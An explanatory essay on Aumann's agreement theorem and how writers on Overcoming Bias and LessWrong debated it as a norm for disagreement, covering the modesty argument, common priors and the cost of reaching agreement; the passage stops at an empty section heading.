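# Aumann's agreement theorem as a norm for discussion on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

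## What does Aumann's theorem say, and why did bloggers read it as advice?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Roughly, two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different opinions on a question of fact while both are fully aware of the difference. Economists applied the idea to markets, where one person's wish to sell gives the other a reason not to buy. Writers on the blog Overcoming Bias applied it to their own arguments from 2006, as did writers on its offshoot LessWrong from 2009. They thought that if ideal reasoners would end up agreeing, people who want the truth and keep disagreeing are probably doing something wrong.

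### The theorem and its proof

The ideal reasoner here is a Bayesian, someone who holds degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them on new evidence using a formula called Bayes' rule. The probability a Bayesian gives to a claim before considering some evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Two people have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information.

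The theorem also depends on common knowledge, which is a stricter condition than the everyday phrase suggests. A fact is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the difference to a summer school with an old puzzle, which he wrote up in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. A teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can tell that she is. Neither can. When the teacher asks again, both can, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean,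 the other child would have answered the first time. Both children already knew what the teacher announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and never reveal it. In this literature, "agreeing to disagree" means having common knowledge that two opinions on a question of fact differ, which, as Aumann summarizes the result, people with the same priors cannot do.

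In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, both of George Mason University, explain the proof in plain English through a story. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of neighbouring windows and see the same car speeding away. They compare impressions until it is common knowledge that John estimates the car's age at X years and Mary at Y. The common set is the collection of every way the world might be in which these estimates are common knowledge.

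John knows more than that the real world is somewhere in this set. He also knows, for example, how clear his view was and how much he understands about cars. These details vary from one possible world to another, but his estimate is X in every world in the set. If he knew only that the real world was in the set, he would know that he had some good reason to say X, without knowing which, and his estimate would still be X. Mary, if she knew only the same thing, would still estimate Y. But the two of them would then have the same information, and people with a common prior and the same information give the same estimate, so X and Y must be the same number.

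The proof uses simple averaging. John's evidence divides the common set into parts, one for each thing he might have seen, and his estimate is X in every part. The estimate for the whole set is a weighted average of the estimates for the parts, so it is also X. The same goes for Mary and Y. Aumann apologised for publishing a result that is trivial once the framework is in place.

### Agreement is not splitting the difference

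Two Bayesians can reach agreement without moving toward each other and meeting somewhere in between. Hal Finney, a software engineer and one of the first contributors to Overcoming Bias, showed this with an example involving two coins.

Coin 1 lands heads with probability 0.6, and coin 2 is fair. Someone flips both out of sight, then shows coin 1 to Ann and coin 2 to Ben. Each must state the probability that both coins landed heads. Ann and Ben both know how the coins are weighted and who has seen which.

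| Coin 1, coin 2 | Probability before anyone looks | Ann's opening estimate | Ben's opening estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heads, tails | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tails, tails | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both coins did land heads. Ann sees heads on coin 1, so she says 0.5, the chance that the fair coin also landed heads. Ben sees heads on coin 2, so he says 0.6, the chance that the weighted coin did. Each can work out that the other would have said 0 after seeing tails, so once they have heard each other, both say 1. A compromise would have given about 0.55, but the correct answer is higher than both opening opinions.

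The example also shows why the theorem allows the initial disagreement. Before they speak, Ann does not know whether Ben's estimate is 0.6 or 0, and Ben is equally unsure about hers. Their opinions are not yet common knowledge, and Bayesians can disagree until they are. Each opinion here summarizes the speaker's evidence, and the listener has to infer what the speaker must have seen to hold it.

### How a conversation between Bayesians would go

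Aumann described the end state but not how people reach it. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process in which two people take turns stating their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other, without ever mentioning any evidence. If they have a common prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they eventually agree. As Aaronson explains, whenever a listener learns something from a statement, they rule out some of the worlds they had thought possible. With a finite number of worlds, this can happen only a finite number of times. Once neither person learns anything more from the other's statements, their opinions are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies.

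Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last round and then suddenly agree. This would look like stubbornness to an onlooker, but each repetition gives the other person information about what the speaker has not seen.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two have used everything they know. Suppose Ann and Ben each see one of two fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 0.5 whatever they saw, so they agree without learning anything from each other. They could have been certain if they had told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in the mathematical sense. If one of the coins is slightly weighted, this example no longer works, because the person looking at the fair coin gives a different estimate for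 heads than for tails.

Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that a Bayesian cannot publicly foresee the direction in which another Bayesian with the same prior will next disagree. In the example of the two coins, suppose Ann has seen heads and gives a probability of 0.5 that both landed heads. Ben can infer her coin from her answer, so he now knows both coins and will reply either 1 or 0. Ann thinks the two replies are equally likely, so on average she expects 0.5, the number she has just given. She knows that his answer will be far from hers, but not in which direction. If she could predict the direction, she would already have reason to move her own estimate that way. The opinions in such a conversation should therefore follow a random walk, a path whose next step nobody can predict from the steps so far.

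Human disagreements, by contrast, are usually predictable. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary answers three, Mary can usually predict that John's next figure will be above three. Cowen and Hanson report that people in laboratory experiments are predictable in the same way. Hanson thought his version more relevant to real life than Aumann's because it applies at any point in a discussion, not only once nobody will change their mind again. He also thought it easier to test, "although far from easy".

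The transcript of a single argument, however, is weak evidence that anyone in it is irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the opening of a conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior. For example, both people might say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The only exceptions are exchanges in which one person claims to be completely sure and the other doesn't agree at once. The case that human disagreement is irrational therefore has to rest on the pattern across many arguments, where the predictability that Cowen and Hanson describe is hard to reconcile with the theory.

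### Why Cowen and Hanson called disagreement dishonest

Cowen and Hanson spent much of their paper, first circulated in 2001, answering the objection that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to real people, who are not Bayesians and have common knowledge of very little. Economists had shown that most of the theorem's assumptions could be loosened.

Even if John and Mary don't know each other's exact estimates, the estimates must be equal if it is common knowledge between them that John's is at least as high as Mary's. If each sees only a small probability that they misheard each other or that one of them is insincere, the gap between their estimates must also be small. They can even be full of biases, provided that each has what Cowen and Hanson call a rational core. Cowen and Hanson compare such a person to a company whose staff are often irrational but whose chief executive treats their reports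 as raw data, corrects for their slant and alone speaks for the firm. Two firms run this way would not agree to disagree, however irrational their staff were. Another of Hanson's results covers reasoners who try to be Bayesian but make errors of computation.

The common prior is the assumption that Aumann's theorem cannot do without. Bayesians with different priors can disagree indefinitely, even when they fully know that they disagree, and theorists have never settled which differences in priors are rational. Cowen and Hanson therefore asked instead whether disagreements are honest. They called a disagreement dishonest, even if nobody lies, when it arises mainly because the disputants break standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to.

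They attribute disagreement to an inborn belief in one's own superior judgement. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists questioned expected to become one of the ten leaders of the field. Human DNA is far too small to hold an opinion on every subject, but it could easily hold the single belief "I reason better than others". People's opinions then vary randomly with their moods, chance impressions and how they first heard of a topic, and this belief stops them from correcting for that variation, so disagreements keep arising.

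Cowen and Hanson argue that people reject this belief in others, as when they complain about a judge who will not step down from a case in which he has an interest, or a manager who overrules better qualified engineers. The belief is also logically awkward, because John's prior implies that John reasons better than Mary if he happens to be John, but that Mary reasons better if he happens to be Mary. How well each of them reasons should depend on things like training and experience, not on which of the two John happens to be.

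The argument is strong on psychology but weaker on the charge of dishonesty. Its examples all concern people who think well of themselves without good reason, and almost everyone in a dispute believes they have good reason. Cowen and Hanson answer that people find those reasons by deceiving themselves, which is plausible but makes the claim difficult for any particular disputant to check. They stated their conclusion tentatively but were blunt about how few people could be exempt. If only one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker who accepted the theory, and two million academics each had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of academics should by now have stopped having such disagreements with each other. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, apart from some relationships that looked more like a cult or a fan club. They called the calculation crude, and it assumes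 that people would notice pairs who had stopped disagreeing.

### From theorem to norm

The argument reached the blog through people who already knew it well. Hanson had been discussing it for years on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, Hanson (1997) described to the list a draft paper extending the results to reasoners with very limited computing power. When Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 in association with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the launch notice, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), listed five contributors: Hanson, Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Peter McCluskey, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The acknowledgements of *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Hanson co-wrote, thank the other four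 for their comments.

The subject also suited the blog's purpose. According to its *About* page, Overcoming Bias's theme is moving beliefs closer to reality despite natural biases, including the bias to believe that one has already corrected for one's biases. That last bias is very close to Cowen and Hanson's explanation of why people disagree. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts until early 2009, when Yudkowsky left to start LessWrong.

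On 10 December 2006, in *Agreeing to Agree*, Finney (2006) called the theorem probably the most interesting, surprising and challenging result in the study of human bias. He wrote that it obviously fails as a description of how people behave. People disagree persistently, and they treat "let's agree to disagree" as a mark of respect. But it still holds as a norm for how rational people ought to think, just as the rules of arithmetic still hold when people make mistakes in adding up. Aaronson later argued similarly that even someone who thinks nearly everyone else is irrational would have to accept the theorem as an ideal to aim for.

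Finney was struck by how hard people resisted the theorem. He observed that they often ruefully admit that people in general are overconfident, but resist the conclusion that their own opinions are probably no better than average. Many looked for loopholes. He granted that loopholes exist, chiefly that the theorem assumes Bayesian reasoners with common priors, but thought later extensions had made them harder to use as an excuse. One reader replied under the post that the theorem is not a norm at all, and that in a simulation the reader had run, agreeing made people less likely to be right. The comment gave no details of the simulation.

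Finney wrote that the theorem had made him less committed to his positions and readier to think that the other person had good reasons. He was still sometimes unpersuaded, but he now recognised that to keep disagreeing he had to regard the other person as irrational and biased. He suspected that many people who disagree do this without noticing. He did not set out a procedure for two people who still disagree after exchanging their arguments. Yudkowsky posted an essay on that question the same day.

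## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky think people should do when they disagree?

In an essay of 10 December 2006, Yudkowsky attacked what he called the modesty argument, the claim that people who still disagree after trading arguments should each move toward the other until they agree. He thought Hanson held this view, and the two had been arguing about it for years. When Finney asked how the procedure was supposed to work, Yudkowsky described two people who lay out their reasons and still disagree. Each treats the other's continued disagreement as further evidence and moves partway toward the other's estimate, and they repeat this until their estimates match.

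Finney doubted that anyone would defend this version, at least on the basis of Aumann's theorem. It doesn't fit his two-coin example, in which both people should raise their estimates after hearing each other. He thought the theorem's force came from each person holding their ground while knowing what the other would infer from that. When people don't reason about each other this way, he thought, disagreement is less significant and it is hard to draw a firm rule.

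### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky argued that the modesty argument imitates the agreement of Bayesians without reproducing its cause. Five accurate maps of a city will agree, but someone can also invent five matching maps without looking at the city. Bayesians agree because each is trying to be accurate, and Aumann's theorem doesn't assume that they also want to agree. People who do aim for agreement may end up with matching beliefs that are no closer to the truth.

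Yudkowsky accepted that averaging improves the accuracy of a group. Suppose that he gives natural selection a probability of 0.9 and a creationist gives it 0.1. A common way to score such estimates is to square their distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. If natural selection is true, Yudkowsky scores 0.01 and the creationist scores 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If both move to 0.5, both score 0.25. The pair's average improves, but Yudkowsky's own score becomes 25 times worse. He might agree to move out of concern for the creationist's accuracy, but this would give him no reason to think creationism more likely.

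A defender of modesty can answer that neither person knows which of them is the fool, so both should take a gamble that helps on average. Yudkowsky replied that sometimes you do know. A dreamer may feel sure of being awake, but people who are awake would become less accurate if they doubted it. He had first turned against modesty when he imagined a superintelligent machine. The machine would be correct to believe itself superintelligent, even though nearly everyone who had held that belief about themselves before would have been mentally ill.

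Yudkowsky's everyday example was a recorded call between a customer named George and the phone company Verizon. Staff told George that the rate was 0.002 cents per kilobyte, but the company charged him 0.002 dollars, a hundred times as much. Five levels of staff failed to see the difference, and the floor manager cited their agreement as a reason to believe them. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to suggest that George should have started to doubt his arithmetic.

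He also complained that believers in modesty don't practise it. He had seen at least two people accept that a theory of theirs was probably wrong and then carry on as before, on the grounds that science benefits when researchers pursue their own ideas. He conceded that this was no argument against modesty itself, and that he couldn't say in general when modesty fails. His own policy was to judge case by case, knowing that he might favour himself, because being modest every time seemed much worse.

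### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that you can criticise a belief without having a formula for the right one. If someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and its denial 0.9, the figures are wrong because they don't add up to one. A critic might suggest scaling them down to 0.25 and 0.75. The person might know of cases where 0.3 and 0.7 would be better than the critic's figures, but the original figures would still be wrong. Hanson likewise suggested moving to a middle belief to show that a reasonable option exists.

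The comparison holds only in part. Anyone who assigns probabilities of both 0.3 and 0.9 to the same claim has made a mistake that they can fix alone. When two people disagree, the theory implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, but the other may have nothing to correct.

Cowen and Hanson had already advised readers to look for observable signs that people are deceiving themselves about how well they reason on a topic, and to disagree only with people who show those signs more strongly than the readers themselves do. This is very different from always splitting the difference, though the signs are hard to see in oneself.

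Hanson's main challenge to Yudkowsky was to say how people can identify the cases where one side is obviously right. He argued that the impression of being in such a case is a very unreliable sign, because people have it far too often. Until we find reason to think that we make this mistake less than others do, we should rely on the impression less than we are inclined to. In a dispute with creationists, he would follow the rough middle of expert opinion, though he admitted that choosing the experts was difficult. He suspected that the Verizon call had become famous because it was unusual, and that the company is usually right when it disagrees with customers.

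One reader replied that George knew much more than the fact that he was a customer in a dispute. The staff were all reading from the same computer system, so their opinions were not independent, and admitting the error might have forced the company to cut many other bills by 99%. George could also have asked almost anyone outside the company whether a dollar is the same as a cent. The case is therefore a good objection to siding with the majority on one phone call, but a weaker objection to Hanson's view, because he allowed people to weigh evidence about who is reliable.

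### Practising agreement

A 2008 post on Overcoming Bias suggested ways to get better at agreeing. It attributed much of the difficulty to social status. People treat an argument as a contest, and repeated losses reduce their influence, so they bargain over concessions instead of looking for the truth.

The post recommended starting with trivial questions in which neither person has an emotional stake, and with a partner who knows the theory. It advised against taking strong public positions early, because loosely held views are easier to abandon. The hardest advice was to get used to losing status. Readers could make frequent predictions that might turn out wrong, comment on subjects they knew little about, and share half-formed ideas that would attract criticism, all of which should make it less painful to admit a change of mind.

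The post acknowledged the risk that someone who looks foolish in public will have less influence in the next argument, even when they are right. The exercises work best when both people do them. The post offered no evidence that anyone had tried them, but the exercises address what people can lose by changing their minds, which the theorem leaves out.

### What the two men agreed on

In his late 2008 post *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Hanson both believed two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a disagreement "unless something is very wrong".

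Yudkowsky's post is about why such disagreements last anyway. He argued that people reject an idea at once, often because it resembles something they already dismiss, and only then look for a reason. Strangers told him that they would listen if he had a PhD, but he suspected that they would then have found a different objection. Between two rationalists, he expected the real source of a lasting disagreement to be hard to communicate, such as an intuition or a professional habit of thought, or hard to admit, such as pride. He advised each to examine their own reasons and to be very careful about psychoanalysing the other in public. Hanson commented that there need not be a single true objection, since many considerations can add up to a judgement.

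In *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, posted on 10 December 2008, Yudkowsky used arithmetic to show where two such people can get stuck. Suppose Ann and Ben have separate evidence about how a fair coin landed. Ann says the probability of heads is 80%, or odds of 4:1. Because the coin is fair, 4:1 is also the strength of her evidence. Ben hears this and answers 25%, or odds of 1:3. Bayesians combine independent evidence by multiplying the odds, so Ann can work out the strength of Ben's evidence from his answer.

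| What Ben did with Ann's evidence | Ben's own evidence | What Ann should now say |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it at 4:1 | 1:12 | 25% |
| Discounted it to 2:1, and Ann thinks he was right | 1:6 | 25% |
| Discounted it to 2:1, and Ann thinks he was wrong | 1:6 | 40% |

If Ben accepted her evidence in full, Ann should move from 80% to 25%, because his answer already includes everything she knows. If he discounted her evidence and she thinks he was wrong to, she should restore it to 4:1 and multiply by his 1:6, which gives 4:6, or 40%. She is then much closer to Ben, and their remaining disagreement is about how far to trust her.

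This question is much harder than the one about the coin. Ann may already have given her evidence less weight to allow for her own mistakes. She can see her own reasoning better than Ben can, but she also has more motive to flatter herself. Yudkowsky thought that in theory every lasting disagreement would reach this question, where in practice it "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three excuses that people can give for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are plainly bad, they haven't taken my arguments into account, or they trust their own judgement too much. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists.

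Finney repeated his 2006 view more bluntly, commenting that there is no respectful way to agree to disagree. Another reader answered that people may differ in their priors or their reasoning in ways that nobody yet knows how to resolve, so a disagreement can be both honest and reasonable, and the purpose of a debate would then be to locate the exact difference. Hanson replied that either person can always move toward the other, and that it is fair to call someone irrational if failing to move makes them less accurate on average. The reader asked how far to move, and what the average was taken over. No one can apply Hanson's standard to a particular argument without answering both questions.

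### The norm in practice

In *The Rhythm of Disagreement* (June 2008), Yudkowsky reviewed his past disagreements with experts. He had been half right against the computer scientist Judea Pearl and wrong against the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. In a later post he asked what rule covered all these cases, and the best he could offer was to try to get the actual issue right. One reader observed that he never seemed to change an opinion he had already thought through, except very slightly in the case of Bostrom. Another pointed out that many of the cases were one-way disagreements, in which you read a claim and reject it. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to those, because the expert doesn't know that you disagree.

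A disagreement with Hanson was a better test, since each man could answer the other. In late 2008 they debated on Overcoming Bias how suddenly AI would advance, and they later republished the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself would probably leave everything else far behind within weeks or hours, not years or decades. Hanson doubted that one small team could pull ahead so fast. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose group set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The group demonstrated the mouse and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands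 of small insights from a large community.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not reach agreement in their debate. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on "unvetted abstractions", concepts that had not been proven in use. Yudkowsky answered that his model was at least as simple as one in a paper by Hanson, and asked whether this objection was Hanson's real reason for disagreeing. He suspected that Hanson was thinking like an economist, treating AIs as cheaper versions of human workers without looking at how their minds might differ, but he admitted that he could not know what Hanson was thinking. After tiring himself out on a walk trying to trace his own beliefs to their sources, he concluded that neither man could do this for the other. He wrote that he, like Hanson, felt burned by the conversation and doubted that they would finish it.

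Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their AI-foom debate in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the 2011 debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson joked that he had "won", but added that contrarians usually gain votes at such events. Later evidence hasn't settled the disagreement either. Yudkowsky has claimed that events have supported his view more than Hanson's, while another commentator thought that progress up to OpenAI's GPT-4 looked far more like Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

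Hanson and Yudkowsky had unusually good conditions for reaching agreement, since both knew the theory, accepted the norm and spent years on the question. They still disagreed. By the standard they shared, something had gone very wrong, and they could not agree on what it was. But one pair of debaters can't show that the norm is impossible to meet, especially a pair famous for failing to meet it. If they had settled their disagreement in an afternoon, it would not have become a book of more than 700 pages.

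### The dispute in 2017

The idea that disagreement should lower your confidence is respectable in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes that learning of a disagreement can often give you a powerful reason to think your belief false. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued for a much stronger claim in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone as well informed as you are and as good at judging the question.

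In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have told each other everything relevant, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider named Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 0.6, the average. Over thousands of similar cases, Oliver would make smaller errors this way than by siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice know what Oliver knows about their reliability, so they should say 0.6 too. If Adam gives his own reasoning extra weight, he counts it twice, because his 0.8 already includes it.

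The argument is persuasive when both people have the same evidence and differ only in how they judge it. Lewis thought they should also meet in the middle if they had only heard each other's numbers, but the example supports this less well. If they started from even odds and have independent evidence, they should multiply Adam's odds of 4:1 (0.8) by Beatrice's 2:3 (0.4). This gives 8:3, or about 0.73, so settling on the average of 0.6 would discard some of their evidence. Lewis acknowledged in a footnote that straight averaging is not quite the right rule.

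Lewis also answered Yudkowsky's old complaint about scientists who profess modesty and carry on as before. He said people can keep two probabilities, one based on how the evidence looks to them and another that also takes everyone else's opinion into account. This lets them investigate an unpopular theory while expecting it to fail. He thought they should also share the first probability, so that others don't count the same opinion more than once. If Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's opinion, a third person who averages her new probability with Adam's counts Adam twice. Lewis had more trouble with the objection that few experts on disagreement accept a view as strong as his, so a modest person should presumably reject it. He made an exception for modesty itself and admitted that this was inelegant.

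In a book on when to trust experts, published the same year, Yudkowsky argued that modesty requires people to ignore evidence about themselves. They ask how reliable people who think they reason well are, when they should also consider what they have learned about reasoning and how well their methods have worked. By the logic of modesty, if about a third of the moments in which people assume they are awake occur in dreams, you should be only 67% sure that you are awake now. This is a fair objection to a rule based only on how confident people feel. Lewis's rule allows for expertise, intelligence and track record, so the objection does not apply to much of what he proposed.

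Yudkowsky's question about religion is harder for Lewis to answer. Most people believe in God, so an advocate of modesty who doesn't is using his own judgement about whose opinions count. Lewis put the probability of God's existence at about 10%, after discounting believers who had not reached their views independently and giving more weight to better-informed people. Both adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to decide how large they should be. Lewis conceded that such decisions leave a lot of room for error in messy cases.

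Yudkowsky followed something close to the modesty argument with a few people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the time and money they can no longer recover. Yudkowsky wanted a carefully written lesson that local groups could use, while Salamon wanted to find volunteers and improvise. She still disagreed after hearing his reasons, but he trusted his own judgement. The lesson took about two months to write and failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he resolved to avoid disagreements with her that both of them knew about. He gave Bostrom a similar courtesy by occasionally reconsidering an idea about AI that Bostrom valued and he did not.

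The episode supports both sides. Salamon had no majority behind her and a less impressive record at teaching rationality, so deferring to status or numbers would have led Yudkowsky to the same mistake. But he had also used the discretion he recommends, and wrongly concluded that he was the better judge. Lewis would have people treat qualified strangers as peers from the start, whereas Yudkowsky waited to do so until a particular person had proved him wrong. Yudkowsky's approach makes sense if people can usually tell how good their own judgement is, but Cowen and Hanson's whole theory of disagreement is that they can't.

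Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if its advocates outperformed him and others. A reader suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, where a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual. Others replied that some forecasters reliably beat the typical participant, which suggests that people with good judgement shouldn't give everyone equal weight. Both findings fit a moderate modesty, in which people defer a good deal but not equally to everyone.

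Hanson later moved in that direction. In *On Disagreement, Again*, written after rereading Yudkowsky's book, he accepted that someone who is awake can confidently disagree with someone who is half asleep. When his wife wakes him to say that he is snoring, he often denies it, and she is right to ignore him. He now held that people with ordinary expertise may reject a consensus if they can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic impairs most people's thinking. Sleep and the wish to hold socially approved opinions are two examples. He thought that vague suspicion isn't enough, and that anyone who claims better judgement should check whether they defer to people who do even better on the same tests.

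Hanson thought that social approval explained many of his own disagreements, including the hostile reactions to his two books. This explanation suits an author with unpopular views, but he also warned that some people adopt too many unpopular ideas because they like to see themselves as freethinkers.

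## Can people meet the theorem's conditions, and should they aim at agreement?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far people should defer to each other. Other writers doubted that Aumann's theorem has much bearing on people, because people start from different priors, can't do the calculations and rarely have common knowledge of anything complicated. Some also thought that agreement is the wrong goal, even where people can reach it.

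### Different priors

The easiest way to escape the theorem is to say that you and your opponent have different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, answered this by asking where priors come from. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that an experimenter had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, you would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson suggested that the same may be true of beliefs that come from genes. If a brother is more optimistic than his sister only because he inherited a different gene, he has no reason to think that her view is too gloomy.

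Standard models can't express this thought, because everyone in them is certain of everyone's prior from the start. Hanson therefore added an earlier stage, at which people do not yet know which priors they and others will get. He called a person's beliefs at this stage a pre-prior. His main condition, pre-rationality, is that your prior should match what your pre-prior implies once you learn who received which prior. In symbols:

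q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q₁ is the first person's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ are the two people's priors, and E is any event. The second person's prior appears only on the left, so once the first person knows their own prior, they must treat the other person's as giving no further information about E.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, and who attribute this to their different priors. Suppose one of them thinks that an infinite universe would be just as likely if nature had swapped their priors. By Hanson's condition, the probability before the swap is the astronomer's own prior and the probability after it is the colleague's, so the two priors must be equal. To keep disagreeing, each astronomer must believe that their own prior tracks the size of the universe and that the other's doesn't, except where it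 happens to follow their own. Nothing in genetics supports this, because the rules of inheritance are the same for both astronomers. Twelve years later, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarised what such a person must believe as "my prior had special origins".

The argument works only for someone who accepts pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a 2018 LessWrong post, calls Hanson's case "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. According to one LessWrong writer, Yudkowsky thinks every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so you need not give up a prior just because a biased process produced it.

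Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), also rejected the common prior. He wrote that Sunday school teachers partly give five-year-olds their priors, and that the children are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He thought that different priors are much of what makes two people different, and that calculating what you would believe with someone else's prior is very different from believing it. This explains why people keep their own priors, but it gives them no reason to think those priors are more accurate, which was Hanson's question. Aaronson did not think every prior is rational, because "rational" would then mean nothing.

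Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to both blogs, made a more practical objection. He was the reader who told Finney that a disagreement can be honest and reasonable while nobody knows how to resolve the underlying difference. Hanson's argument implies that the astronomers should share a prior, but not which one. Aaronson considered a well-known prior that gives more probability to experiences that a short computer program could generate. He objected that the results often depend on the programming language, and that choosing a language is as arbitrary as choosing a prior.

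### The cost of working it out

Aumann's theorem sets no limit on how long people can talk or how well they can calculate. When Aaronson began his research, he expected people's limited time and calculating ability to explain why honest people disagree. He found that the conversation, at least, can be short.

Suppose two people with a common prior take turns stating their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Aaronson proved that, however much each person knows, their estimates will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. They therefore need at most 1,000 messages for at least a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of each other, and at most 64 for at least a 75% chance of coming within 0.25.

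The messages can also be only two bits long. In one version, each speaker says only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an onlooker who has heard the conversation but has no private evidence. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but with a constant of about 3,000, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

This is because opinions in such a conversation follow a random walk, as Hanson had shown. While the two people are far apart, each message tends to move the listener's estimate by at least ε. Estimates cannot go below 0 or above 1, and a random walk with steps of size ε usually reaches one end of that range after about 1/ε² steps. The proof makes this precise by tracking the average of the squared estimate across all possible worlds. Until the two people are close enough, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average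 cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The result assumes that the two people share a common prior and that each knows how the other's opinion depends on the evidence. Aaronson also calculates the chance of success from the shared prior, so the guarantee can fail if that prior is badly wrong about the world. The paper *Agreeing to disagree politically* adds that the result no longer holds if new evidence arrives from outside during the conversation.

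In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. In an ordinary argument, most people in her position would be pleased if he moved to 15%.

A short conversation can also require a lot of thought. Aaronson designed a procedure that people with limited computing power could use to imitate Bayesians, well enough that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The time it takes does not depend on how much they know but grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1. Aaronson called the procedure "still not practical", though he expected improvements. Wei Dai doubted that improvements would help people, because most can't multiply three-digit numbers in their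 heads.

Hanson asked what follows if people calculate badly. His paper *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) considers two "Bayesian wannabes", whom Cowen and Hanson define as people who can imagine being Bayesians and want their estimates to be as close as possible to the ones they would then have. If the two have a common prior and their estimates pass some simple tests of consistency, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree about an average error, which measures how far off their estimates tend to be.

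An average error, like the thousandth digit of pi, is the same in every possible world. Private evidence about which world is real has no bearing on such a number, so the two people can't explain their disagreement about it by saying that they have seen different things. If John and Mary still disagree about the car after hearing each other out, they must also disagree about how well one of them reasons. The title of the draft that Hanson announced in 1997 is blunter, "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

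An experiment gives this some support. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave participants enough information to reach agreement, but the participants kept disagreeing. They used information they saw directly well, but gave less weight to information they had to infer from what others did. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of each other's ability to make decisions.

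Outside a laboratory, it is harder to judge how much scepticism is too much. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a person who disagrees with someone can change their mind about the topic or decide that one or both of them is not rational enough for the theory to apply. Hanson's result is compatible with either response.

Under the usual Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational to let your opinions drift in a direction you can predict. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people's opinions move apart predictably, but argues that this can be rational and that the usual assumptions should be dropped. If he is right, the predictability of human arguments is much weaker evidence against the people having them.

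### What common knowledge requires

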